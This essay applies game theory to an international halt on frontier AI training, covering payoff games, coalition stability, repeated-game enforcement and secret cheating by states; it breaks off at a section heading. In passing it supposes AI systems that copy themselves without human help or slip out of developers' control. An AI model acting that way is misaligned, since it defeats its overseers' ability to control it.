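# Self-enforcing treaties and a halt to frontier AI training

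## What a self-enforcing agreement is and what an AI halt would ask of states

A self-enforcing agreement is one that every party prefers to join and keep, given what the others will do, with no outside enforcer. Economists developed the idea for pollution treaties, and since about 2025 several authors have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose the US and Chinese governments both come to believe that a race to build ever more capable AI might end in disaster. Both might then prefer a joint halt, but each might keep racing anyway, because a government that pauses alone falls behind and still has to live with whatever its rival builds.

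A halt means an agreed stop to training AI systems beyond a set limit of computation or capability, either for a fixed time or until the parties meet some condition. As of December 2026 no treaty imposes one, but governments and laboratory heads are discussing the subject. In September the United States and China agreed to open a dialogue on AI, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The same month, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic called for a slower pace and won support from the heads of rival firms, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

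### What a halt would forbid

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit a very large body of data. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The simplest halt is a ceiling on the number of operations in a run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty of this type, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) as a threat to human survival. It bans runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so developers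 could keep using existing models of that size but could not train new ones.

A cap on training computation would not stop AI capability from rising, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a run at the legal limit would match a run nine times as large today after two years, and one 81 times as large after four. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold on its own. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable, although they concede that banning research is normally a bad idea. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on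 training computation alone and accepts that capability would keep rising under it.

Different versions of a halt would require quite different things of a government. Under the stricter version, it would have to let inspectors into its data centres to check what the chips are doing. It would also have to monitor people with the relevant skills, who number in the thousands or tens of thousands by Scher and colleagues' estimate. It would forgo the benefits of better AI, and the United States would also give up its lead.

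Parties could also define the limit by what AI systems can do. Finke's examples include a system that can copy itself without human help or perform a large share of today's mental work. The halt could then begin only when an agreed measurement triggers it. The closest thing to a worked example is a proposal for companies. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers track perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve. Developers would agree on a value that none of them will go below until they have reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Governments could adopt the same arrangement.

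They would also inherit its problems. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. This lowers their perplexity per piece, so a naive comparison would place Anthropic closer to any limit than it really is. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A developer could presumably use that stage to make its model much more capable while staying within the limit.

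Scher and colleagues object to waiting for a trigger because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, and because once a dangerous system exists, a treaty has to control running it as well as training, which requires much more intrusive inspection. Governments may find it easier to sign while the limit is still some way off, but this mostly postpones the difficulty, since states will be tempted to cheat once the trigger is met and they have to stop.

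### Few states, and nobody above them

A frontier training run, meaning one that aims at the most capable systems of its time, needs thousands of specialised and expensive chips, so only a few states matter to a halt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the contest with only two players because so few places have the computing infrastructure and the talent. The small number is an advantage, since Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that self-enforcing agreements can do little when many countries share the problem. By comparison, close to 150 governments signed the climate convention of 1992.

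The list would probably grow beyond two, however. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a pact binding only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up.

Courts enforce contracts within a country. The nearest equivalent between countries is the International Court of Justice, which is a poor substitute, according to a chapter on environmental treaties from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. An injured country can take an offender to the Court, but nobody can make the offender appear, or bear the punishment if it loses. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions that bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members can veto such an order. The United States and China are both permanent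 members, so the Council has no way to punish either of the two states whose compliance would matter most.

A state can often also leave a treaty lawfully. Finke reviewed the exit terms of eight sets of agreements on arms and the environment and found that none lists conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly explain how a single member may withdraw. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, for instance, allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice if it judged that "extraordinary events" had endangered its "supreme interests". North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Many members still refuse to recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea has nuclear weapons.

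Enforcement is left to the other parties, who can impose sanctions, treat the offender as untrustworthy in future dealings, or resume training themselves. Finke expects great powers to keep a cap mainly to protect their reputations. The draft by Scher and colleagues also relies on its members, whose responses would escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to active disruption of the offender's programme. All of these measures have drawbacks for the states that carry them out, so a threat of punishment deters only if those states would still want to follow through after the breach.

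### Four payoffs and two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a compact way to write down the problem. Take two states, each of which either races or pauses. Four letters stand for what a state gets. T is its payoff from racing while the rival pauses, C its payoff when both pause, R its payoff when both race, and S its payoff from pausing while the rival races. (Letters vary between authors. In *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, R is the reward for mutual restraint.)

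Let T be 5, C be 3, R be 1 and S be 0. The numbers are invented, and for now only their order matters. If the rival pauses, a state gets 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Either way, the state does better by racing, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. A game with T > C > R > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

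An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. In this game the only equilibrium is for both states to race, and a signed promise to pause doesn't change that. An outside authority that could fine any state that races would change it. A fine of 3 would lower T to 2 and R to −2 and leave C and S unchanged, so pausing would give each state a higher payoff whatever its rival does.

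Now suppose there is no authority to impose a fine, but racing carries a danger of its own, such as developers losing control of a very capable system. Suppose also that both governments put the expected damage at 3 whenever anybody races. Like the fine, this damage falls on a state that races, but it also falls on a state that paused.

| What the two states do | Payoff | Original numbers | Fine of 3 on whoever races | Shared danger of 3 if anyone races |
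|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival pauses | T | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Both pause | C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | R | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| It pauses, the rival races | S | 0 | 0 | −3 |

With the shared danger, a state does best to pause if its rival pauses (3 against 2). If its rival races, it still does best to race (−2 against −3), since the danger is there either way and racing at least offers a chance of winning. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or an assurance game. It has two equilibria, one with both states pausing and one with both racing, and a treaty can move them from the second to the first. Such a treaty is self-enforcing in the plainest sense, because neither side wants to break it as long as it expects the other to comply.

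A government that thinks its rival will really pause with probability q should expect to do better by pausing when q(C − T) is greater than (1 − q)(R − S). With a shared danger of 3, q has to exceed one half, but with a danger of 5 it only has to exceed one quarter. A government that fears the technology more therefore needs less trust in its rival, and inspections help by raising q.

The first game turns into the second when the shared danger is high enough that T drops below C, which with these numbers happens once the danger exceeds 2. Roussel and colleagues find the same kind of switch in a fuller model that also includes the gap between the two states and the size of the winner's advantage. They stress that governments act on the danger they perceive, whatever the true danger is.

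People disagree about which game describes the actual situation. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a fair argument against pausing alone, but it only shows that R is above S, which is true in both games. The disagreement that matters is over T and C, that is, whether a government would rather win a race against a rival that has stopped or have nobody race at all. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue for the trust dilemma. In their view, anyone who thinks that superintelligence would bring decisive military power and that states put survival first must also accept that a race towards it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. This is a good argument against people who hold both beliefs.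 It is much less persuasive to a government that expects AI to be a powerful but manageable technology, because that government's T stays high.

### Joining, complying and lasting

The payoffs describe two states at one moment. A real treaty also depends on whether states will join, whether they will comply, and whether the bargain will last as capabilities change.

Getting states to join a treaty is difficult because they can free ride, enjoying the benefits of others' restraint without restraining themselves. Economists use models of coalitions to work out how many countries gain by being inside a treaty, and the membership lists of past treaties also offer evidence about joining. But a long list can leave out the states that matter most. By Finke's account, 95 states have signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and none of them has nuclear weapons. An AI halt joined by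 a hundred governments but not the United States or China would similarly leave out the states it most needed to restrain.

Evidence on compliance comes from theory, experiments and history. Models of repeated games show when the fear of later retaliation outweighs the gain from cheating now, and experimenters have had volunteers play such games for money. Some of the history is discouraging. Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted to a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 189 parties. For AI, much also depends on whether inspectors could find a hidden stock of chips, which is an engineering question.

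Whether an agreement lasts depends on how fast the payoffs change after it is signed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, and in 2002 the United States withdrew, citing new threats and the changes since the Soviet collapse. AI changes much faster than missile defence did, so measurements of AI progress are relevant evidence, along with the history of withdrawals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that if chips keep accumulating during a halt, a state that secretly resumes training will need less time to reach the frozen frontier the later it starts. That shortens the response window, the time the other side has to detect the breach and act before the cheater's lead becomes decisive. Two governments could therefore be right to sign such a halt and both have good reason to leave it a few years later, even if neither has cheated.

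## Coalition models: why stable treaties tend to be small or shallow

Economists have studied what leads states to sign treaties more closely than any other aspect of treaties. The main obstacle to signing is free riding, which becomes more tempting as a treaty grows because each new signatory adds to the benefits that outsiders get without joining.

The usual model is a two-stage game. In the first stage, each country decides separately whether to sign. In the second, every country chooses how much effort to make, such as how far to cut its emissions. The signatories choose their efforts together to maximise the sum of their payoffs, while each outsider maximises its own. Economists solve the game backwards, first working out what a group of any given size would do and then which groups would hold together if every country could foresee this.

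A coalition is stable if no member would do better by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would do better by joining (external stability). *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces these tests to work on price cartels by d'Aspremont and co-authors in 1983. Firms face a temptation similar to that of countries considering a treaty, since a firm outside a cartel benefits from the high price that members keep up by holding back their own output. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994) applied the tests to environmental treaties and found that only a few countries, typically two or three, would sign without further inducement.

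In the internal test, a country thinking of leaving assumes that all the other members will stay in the treaty and only adjust their efforts to its absence. This assumption matters a great deal later on.

### Three signatories, however many countries

The small coalition follows from a few lines of algebra. Let a country's payoff be b times the total effort of all countries, minus half of c times the square of its own effort. Here b is what a unit of effort made anywhere is worth to each country, and c sets how quickly a country's own effort becomes expensive. (The small c has nothing to do with C, the payoff when both states pause.)

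An outsider's next unit of effort costs c times the effort it has already made and brings it a benefit of b, so it adds effort until the two are equal, at b/c. A member of a group of k counts the benefit to all k members, so it stops at kb/c. A country that joins therefore raises its own effort, and each existing member does a little more too, because it now counts the benefit to one more country.

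To keep the formulas short, measure effort in units of b/c and payoffs in units of b²/c. With N countries and k signatories:

- Each signatory supplies k and each outsider supplies 1, so total effort is k² + N − k.
- A signatory's payoff is total effort minus k²/2, which comes to k²/2 − k + N.
- If it leaves, k − 1 signatories remain, each supplying k − 1. The leaver supplies 1 at a cost of 1/2, and its payoff is k² − 3k + N + 3/2.

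Staying is at least as good as leaving when k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0. The left side factors into (k − 1)(k − 3), so the condition holds only for k from 1 to 3. It doesn't depend on N, so at most three countries sign whether the world has five countries or two hundred.

Here are the payoffs with ten countries.

| Signatories | Total effort | Payoff of a signatory | Payoff of an outsider | What a signatory would get by leaving |
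|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

The group of three is only just stable, because a member gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, and the usual convention is that an indifferent country stays. No fourth country joins, since its payoff would drop from 15.5 to 14. If all ten signed, each would get 50, more than five times what it gets with no treaty, but any one of them could get 81.5 by leaving while the other nine stayed in.

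The more countries there are, the smaller the share of the gains from full cooperation that a treaty of three captures, measured by the countries' combined payoff. With three countries the share is 100%, because all of them have signed. With ten it is about 12%, and with a hundred it is about 0.1%.

The limit has changed little when economists have varied the formulas. Barrett's 1994 paper contains a case like the one above, with constant damage per unit of pollution and quadratic costs, where the limit is three members, according to Kolstad (2014), in *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences*. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, finds a limit of three with one formula for the benefit of emitting and two with another. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, in a 2006 paper that Grabisch and colleagues review, found a limit of four with quadratic benefits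 and damages.

In Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, countries negotiate over many periods, choose how long the treaty lasts, and include investment in green technology in its terms. At most three join, even if countries are extremely patient, because patience raises the value of staying outside as well as the value of being a member.

These limits depend on the formulas used for costs and benefits. Other formulas can make much larger groups stable, even when there is a lot to gain, so the number three should not be taken too literally. The free-riding problem behind it arises under a wider range of assumptions.

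### When pausing is all or nothing

Countries can cut emissions by varying amounts, but some obligations are closer to yes or no. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) analyses the second kind and reaches an even simpler result.

Suppose again that there are ten countries. A country gives up 5 by pausing, and each country that pauses gives 2 to every country, including itself. A country that pauses alone gets 2 − 5 = −3, so none does. Two that pause together get 4 − 5 = −1 each, and three get 6 − 5 = 1 each, so three is the smallest group that gains by pausing.

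Three is also the stable size. If one member leaves, the other two would lose by continuing to pause, so they resume training too, and the leaver gets 0 instead of 1. An outsider gets 6 without pausing and would get only 8 − 5 = 3 by joining as the fourth pauser, so it stays out. Kolstad explains that the group holds together because any one defection would make it fall apart. This is true only of the smallest viable group, since a group of four could lose a member and still find pausing worthwhile.

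In general, the stable size is the smallest whole number above the cost of pausing divided by the benefit per pauser. A larger benefit therefore means a smaller treaty. Keeping the cost at 5 and the number of countries at ten:

| Benefit per pauser | Stable group | Total gain with that group | Total gain if all ten paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 3 | 45 | 150 |
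| 3 | 2 | 50 | 250 |

With a benefit of 0.6, nine of the ten countries sign and get 90% of the possible gain, but the possible gain is small. With a benefit of 3, two sign and 80% of the possible gain is lost. Barrett gives a more extreme example in which all 150 countries can cooperate, where the cost is 149 and the benefit per cooperator is 1. So the treaties that attract nearly everyone are mostly the ones that matter least. When Kolstad adds concern for other countries' welfare to the payoffs, countries are willing to act in more situations without a treaty, but the stable groups get even smaller.

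This pattern holds only while there is a dilemma. If the benefit per pauser rises above 5, a country gains by pausing on its own and needs no treaty. Barrett thinks rich countries were in this position with the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and would have wanted it even if nobody else had acted. A government that expected its own next training run to end in disaster for its people would also gain by pausing alone. Governments need a treaty if they are somewhat less alarmed and think a pause is worth having only if others join. Within that range, more alarm makes the stable group smaller.

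The model predicts how many countries sign, but not which ones. Each country would rather be one of the seven outsiders, with a payoff of 6, than one of the three members, with a payoff of 1, but would rather be a member than have no treaty. Barrett notes that this makes signing a game of chicken, in which each country holds out in the hope that others will give in first. Holding out could delay real negotiations for a long time, but the model doesn't include delays.

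### Depth against breadth

Barrett predicted in 1994 that treaties would be "broad but shallow, or deep but narrow", in the words of a column on the economics site VoxEU. A treaty's depth is how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. According to Kolstad's summary of Barrett's simulations, a treaty could have many members, but then they gained little over having no treaty.

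Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, treat emitting and cleaning up as separate choices and let the signatories commit to their targets before the outsiders respond. In their model, large coalitions become stable when cleaning up is cheap, but then each country would clean up about as much on its own, so the coalition adds very little. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that a treaty is working, and may even be a sign that it requires little.

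A broad, shallow treaty can still achieve more than a deep, narrow one. In the models so far, the signatories always choose the target that maximises their joint payoff. Finus drops this assumption in *Modesty Pays*, and Finus and Maus (2008) develop the idea in *Modesty May Pay!* Suppose that the signatories act on only a fraction α of the benefit to their group, so that each supplies αk instead of k. Membership is then less of a burden, and leaving is less attractive because the others' smaller effort leaves less to free ride on.

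In the ten-country example with quadratic costs, the condition for staying becomes α²k² − 4αk + 2α + 1 ≤ 0, which turns back into the earlier one when α is 1. It gives these results:

| Fraction of the joint benefit acted on | Stable group | Effort per signatory | Total effort | Payoff of a signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 |
| 0.65 | 5 | 3.25 | 21.25 | 16.0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 22 | 17.5 |
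| 0.35 | 10 | 3.5 | 35 | 28.9 |

The modest treaty brings in all ten countries and more than doubles the total effort of the ambitious one, but that total is still far below the 100 that would be best for everyone. The effort per signatory barely changes from row to row. Under the condition, a signatory never does more than about 3.7 times what an outsider does, however large the group, so a modest target works by getting more countries to take on roughly the same burden each. The full solution would need each country to do ten times as much as an outsider, and no version of this treaty can hold them to that. Finus expects signatories to see the advantage and set the target just low enough to bring in as many countries as possible.

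Governments could make an AI halt more modest by setting a higher ceiling on computation, shortening its term, or capping training while leaving research alone. Whether this is a good trade for wider participation depends on how the danger grows. If every increase in capability adds some risk, a fairly high ceiling that all the relevant states observe could be better than a low one that only two of them observe. If the danger begins at a particular level of capability, a ceiling above that level gains nothing, and nobody knows where that level is. The pollution models include no such threshold, so they only partly support a more modest AI halt.

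### What a departing country expects the others to do

The limit of three depends on the assumption that when one country leaves, the rest stay. Other economists have replaced that assumption and reached very different results.

In a series of papers from the 1990s, Chander and Tulkens assumed that any departure destroys the treaty. Countries that leave together may cooperate with each other, but each remaining country goes back to acting alone. Economists call the agreements that survive this test the gamma-core. In the ten-country example, a single country that left the full treaty would get 9.5 instead of 50, and nine countries that left together would get 41.5 each. The treaty of all ten is stable, and it achieves the full gains from cooperation.

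The threat to disband is weak because, after one country has left, the other nine get 41.5 each if they carry on as a group and only 9.5 each if they disband. A country thinking of leaving might reasonably expect them to stay together, in which case it would get 81.5. Grabisch and colleagues report that Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis described the expectation of collapse as "phobic" and the expectation that everyone else will stay as optimistic.

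Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis proposed something in between, which economists call farsighted stability. A country that considers leaving asks whether its departure would lead others to leave as well, and where the process would stop. A rough version of the reasoning, with countries leaving one at a time, is easy to apply to the ten-country example:

1. Three is stable, as before.
2. A member of a group of four gets 14 and would get 15.5 outside a group of three, so four is unstable.
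3. A country that leaves a group of five therefore starts a slide. The group drops to four, another member leaves, and the slide stops at three. The first leaver ends up with 15.5, but it had 17.5, so it would have done better to stay. Five is stable.
4. Groups of six and seven slide to five, where an outsider gets 29.5. Their members get only 22 and 27.5, so they leave.
5. A member of a group of eight gets 34. Since leaving would again end in a group of five and a payoff of 29.5, it stays. Eight is stable, while nine and ten are not.

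| What a country expects after it leaves | Largest stable group among ten | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| The others stay and adjust their effort | 3 | 16 |
| Others keep leaving for as long as it pays them | 8 | 66 |
| The whole treaty collapses | 10 | 100 |

All three rows have the same payoffs and differ only in the expectation. The models themselves contain little evidence about which expectation governments hold.

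In Harstad's answer, the remaining members sign a short treaty and wait for the leaver to come back. This alone doesn't help, since he finds that treaties covering investment as well as emissions still have at most three members. It can help if the treaty limits only emissions and lets each member decide how much to invest in green technology. Members invest little under a short treaty, because a country with a lot of green technology expects the others to ask it for larger cuts in the next round. A country that stays out then suffers from everyone's low investment as well as their higher emissions. If countries are patient enough and the technology is neither too cheap nor too expensive, this can hold together a much larger coalition, sometimes one that includes every country. The result disappears if the length of the treaty is fixed in advance.

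In the yes-or-no version, the payoffs determine how the remaining countries react to a departure, so no assumption about their reaction is needed. Two countries lose if they pause without the others, so they stop pausing. With only two parties, the disagreement between the schools also disappears, because a departure leaves a single state and no coalition that could stay together or collapse.

### How far the reasoning carries over to AI

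Each tonne of pollution a country cuts helps by the same amount whatever other countries do, so three signatories achieve something even if no one else joins them. A halt to frontier AI training may not work that way. If the fear is that somebody will build a system nobody can control, a single holdout could do so while everyone else pauses.

Economists call the extreme version of this a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's benefit depends on the smallest contribution. A dyke that protects several villages is the standard example. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, apply the same two-stage game to this problem and get results quite unlike those for pollution.

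Suppose that three states can train frontier systems. Pausing costs each of them 5, and each gains a benefit of 6 if all three pause but nothing if any of them races. If all three pause, each gets a net gain of 1. A state that resumes training saves the 5 but loses the 6, so it gets 0. No state can free ride, because the benefit disappears when any state defects. Now suppose that pausing costs the third state 7, perhaps because its government has higher hopes for the technology. That state would get −1 from the halt, so it refuses and the halt fails. But the other two would gain 2 between them from a halt, so they could pay the third state a little more than 1 to take part.

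Caparrós and Finus prove more general results of the same kind. If the countries are identical, they all want the same level of effort and don't need a treaty to reach it. If they differ, no coalition that raises the common level is stable without payments between members, because the least interested country would be better off outside. With suitable payments, there is always at least one stable coalition that makes everyone better off than they would be without a treaty.

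A weakest-link game has many equilibria, since no country wants to do more than the least active one. For their claim about identical countries, Caparrós and Finus explicitly assume that countries settle on the best of these equilibria. Governments that distrust each other might well settle on a worse one. This is the trust dilemma again, and it means a treaty can still be useful even when all the parties want the same outcome.

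A real halt would probably fall somewhere between the two cases. A racer that is far behind weakens a halt gradually, at a speed that depends on how far behind it started. Scher and colleagues guess that a pact between the United States and China might last a couple of years before another country caught up. Until then, the two states' restraint benefits everyone, as cutting pollution does, and a third state can free ride on it.

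Outsiders might also speed up. *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems* (Finus 2004) describes how this happens with oil. When signatories burn less, the price falls and outsiders burn more. A halt in the leading countries could presumably release chips and researchers in the same way, making racing cheaper for everyone else unless the treaty controlled where they went.

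A limit of three signatories is disastrous for a climate treaty, since two hundred countries share the atmosphere, but it would not constrain a halt to frontier training if two or three states account for nearly all of it. In Kolstad's model, where countries differ in size, size does not affect the incentive to join, but a coalition of large countries cuts far more pollution than one with the same number of small countries. VoxEU reports that when Osmani and Tol allowed countries to form two separate agreements, the second helped noticeably if there were few countries and hardly at all if there were many. If allied governments formed their own pact alongside one between the United States and China, the small number of countries involved would again make it useful.

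There are two reasons to doubt this, and the first is that countries differ. Most of the models assume identical countries, which doesn't fit a race with a leader and followers. Grabisch and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Pavlova and de Zeeuw that allows differences in both costs and damages. Large coalitions can then be stable, but only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good, so the treaty grows without reducing emissions much. Finus adds in the survey that the countries with the most to contribute are often the ones that gain least. For climate these include China and Russia, where cuts are cheap, and Russia might gain farmland from warming. The leader in AI is in a similar position if it has the most to stop and believes it would have won the race.

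Entry also gets cheaper over time. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a result that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> in four years, which many more states and companies could afford. In the pollution model, each newcomer is one more outsider, while the treaty still has only three members. In the weakest-link model, any newcomer that cannot be persuaded or stopped can undo the halt alone. A pact of two that covers nearly everyone able to do such training when the parties sign it might therefore leave out many others a few years later.

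The most worrying assumption, however, is about compliance. Coalition models analyze which countries sign, and assume that signatories keep their promises and that everyone can see who has left. Barrett made the compliance assumption deliberately in 1998, to test whether a strong norm of keeping promises would make deep treaties possible. It hardly did, and Barrett concluded that free riding limits cooperation and that compliance needs little separate enforcement. The argument is that the worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had withdrawn, so a treaty that can deter withdrawal can also deter cheating.

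That is reasonable for pollution but doubtful for AI. With just two states, let the cost of pausing be 5 and the benefit to each state be 3 per pauser. In the letters used earlier, T is 3, C is 1, R is 0 and S is −2, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Yet in the coalition model both states sign and pause, because a state that leaves openly cannot get T. Its rival sees it leave and resumes training, so its payoff falls from 1 to 0. A state that stays in the treaty but trains in secret gets T until the rival notices, and the rival meanwhile gets S. Secret cheating is therefore worse for the rival than open withdrawal, and if the head start were decisive, the rival might resume too late to matter. For a halt between two states, getting both to sign may be comparatively easy, and most of the difficulty is what either could do before the other found out.

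## Repeated-game models: when the threat to resume training keeps a halt in place

Governments that had signed a halt would decide every month whether to keep it, and each could base its decision on what the other had done. If one trained in secret, the other could punish it by resuming the race. The threat works only if the cheater cares enough about the future, the rival notices in time, and the rival is willing to follow through.

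### How the prospect of a race can hold a halt together

Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and S = 0 every period without end. Each pauses as long as both have always paused, but races forever once either has raced. Game theorists call this strategy Grim, a harsh kind of trigger strategy.

Whether the rule works depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a state gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. With δ = 0.8, keeping the halt is worth 3 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.64 × 3 and so on, or 15 in total. Cheating yields 5 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth 9 after discounting, so the state keeps the halt. With δ = 0.4, keeping the halt is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the state cheats. The two are equal at δ = 0.5.

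The general result is the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it. In the example, that payoff is 1, since a state can always race.

The theorem shows that a halt is possible but gives little reason to expect one, because it also permits many other outcomes. Patient states could sustain a lopsided deal in which one races every fourth period while the other always pauses, since their average payoffs would be 3.5 and 2.25, both well above 1. Racing forever also remains an equilibrium, as Gan finds in a model of an AI pause. Barrett complains that the one-shot game cannot explain why countries ever cooperate, while the endlessly repeated game cannot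 explain why they sometimes don't.

The model also assumes that the states face the same payoffs every period, know of no last period, and see violations. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI.

### What a delay in noticing does

Suppose a state starts training in secret and its rival responds L periods later. The cheater gets T for L periods and R ever after. A payoff of x in every period is worth x/(1 − δ) in total, and the same stream starting L periods later is worth δ<sup>L</sup> times as much. Therefore:

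- Keeping the halt is worth C/(1 − δ).
- Cheating is worth T(1 − δ<sup>L</sup>)/(1 − δ) + Rδ<sup>L</sup>/(1 − δ).
- Keeping the halt is at least as good when δ<sup>L</sup> ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The numerator is what the cheater gains per period before the response, and the denominator is how far its payoff per period falls when the response comes. With the example payoffs the fraction is one half, so δ must be at least 0.5 if L is 1, 0.89 if L is 6 and 0.94 if L is 12. L must include the whole delay between the breach and the response, including the time it takes to restart training.

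Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, derive the same thresholds for two firms that keep prices high without a formal agreement. They mention that the US government has bought vaccines in bulk to undo collusion. When contracts are larger and less frequent, a bidder gains more by undercutting the others, and their retaliation comes later.

With these payoffs, ordinary impatience hardly threatens the halt. If a period is a month, the required factor of 0.94 amounts to about 0.5 over a year, and few governments can be so short-sighted that they value next year at half of this year. A government with a yearly factor of 0.95 would keep the example halt unless it could cheat unanswered for more than thirteen years.

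However, with C and R held at 3 and 1, the result depends heavily on T, and an AI lead might be worth much more than 5.

| Payoff from racing alone (T) | δ<sup>L</sup> must be at least | Longest delay the halt survives at 0.95 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 13.5 years |
| 10 | 0.78 | 4.9 years |
| 20 | 0.89 | 2.2 years |
| 100 | 0.98 | 5 months |

This is also why the assumption of unchanging payoffs matters. If chips accumulate during a halt and T rises with them, a delay that was harmless when the parties signed could be too long a few years later.

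The two states will also have different payoffs. A leader that expects to do well in an open race has a higher R, so it loses less if the halt ends. If its R is 2, its δ<sup>L</sup> has to be at least 0.67, while the follower still needs only 0.5. Ivaldi and colleagues find the same for a firm with low costs, which can survive a price war comfortably. Their remedy is to give that firm a larger share of the market. If the terms of a halt favour the leader, so that its C rises to 3.5 and the follower's falls to 2.5, the leader needs 0.5 and the follower 0.63. The higher of the two thresholds then falls from 0.67 to 0.63. A halt that preserves part of the leader's advantage may therefore be easier to keep than an equal one, up to the point where the follower is better off racing.

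Evidence of cheating will often be ambiguous. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a model in which each firm sees only its own sales, which sometimes collapse by chance. The firms cannot ignore a collapse, because each would then undercut the other and blame bad luck. So they answer every collapse with a price war just long enough to make cheating unattractive, even though in equilibrium nobody has cheated. If chance collapses occur in one period out of five, the discount factor the firms need to sustain collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If they occur in more than half of periods, no discount factor is high enough.

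Governments that rely on disputed intelligence about a hidden data centre would face a similar choice. If they never react to unclear evidence, they invite cheating, but if they do react, they will sometimes resume training when nobody has cheated. A price war costs firms some profit for a while, but even a short return to racing could permanently raise AI capabilities. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends the folk theorem to imperfect signals. Its central condition is that the signals make it possible to tell violations by different players apart. A cache of smuggled chips that could belong to either country's companies would not meet that condition.

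### When the breakout comes first

So far we have assumed that the rival's response removes the cheater's advantage. Suppose instead that secret training becomes decisive after D periods, before the rival can respond. The cheater gets T in each of those periods and W in every later period, whatever the rival does. If W, like T, is 5, cheating gives 5 in every period and keeping the halt gives 3, so cheating is better at every discount factor. If W is above T, a more patient state is even more tempted to cheat, because the larger payoff comes later.

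The risk that the breakout fails can still deter a cheater. Let q be the chance that it succeeds before the rival responds. A very patient state compares C with qW + (1 − q)R, and keeps the halt if q is no more than (C − R)/(W − R). This limit is 1/2 when W = 5 and 1/10 when W = 21. If a secret programme had a 5% chance of becoming decisive each month, the halt could survive a delay of thirteen months before the rival responds when W = 5, but only two months when W = 21.

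Gan uses the same ratio in a model where nobody can respond to a late breakout, and adds the cost of monitoring and a response window that shrinks as computing power grows. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simpler model and reaches a similar criterion, that the most stable agreement is the one that least improves the first defector's chance of winning the race. A treaty could limit that improvement by slowing secret training as well as by speeding up inspections.

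### Whether the victim would carry out the threat

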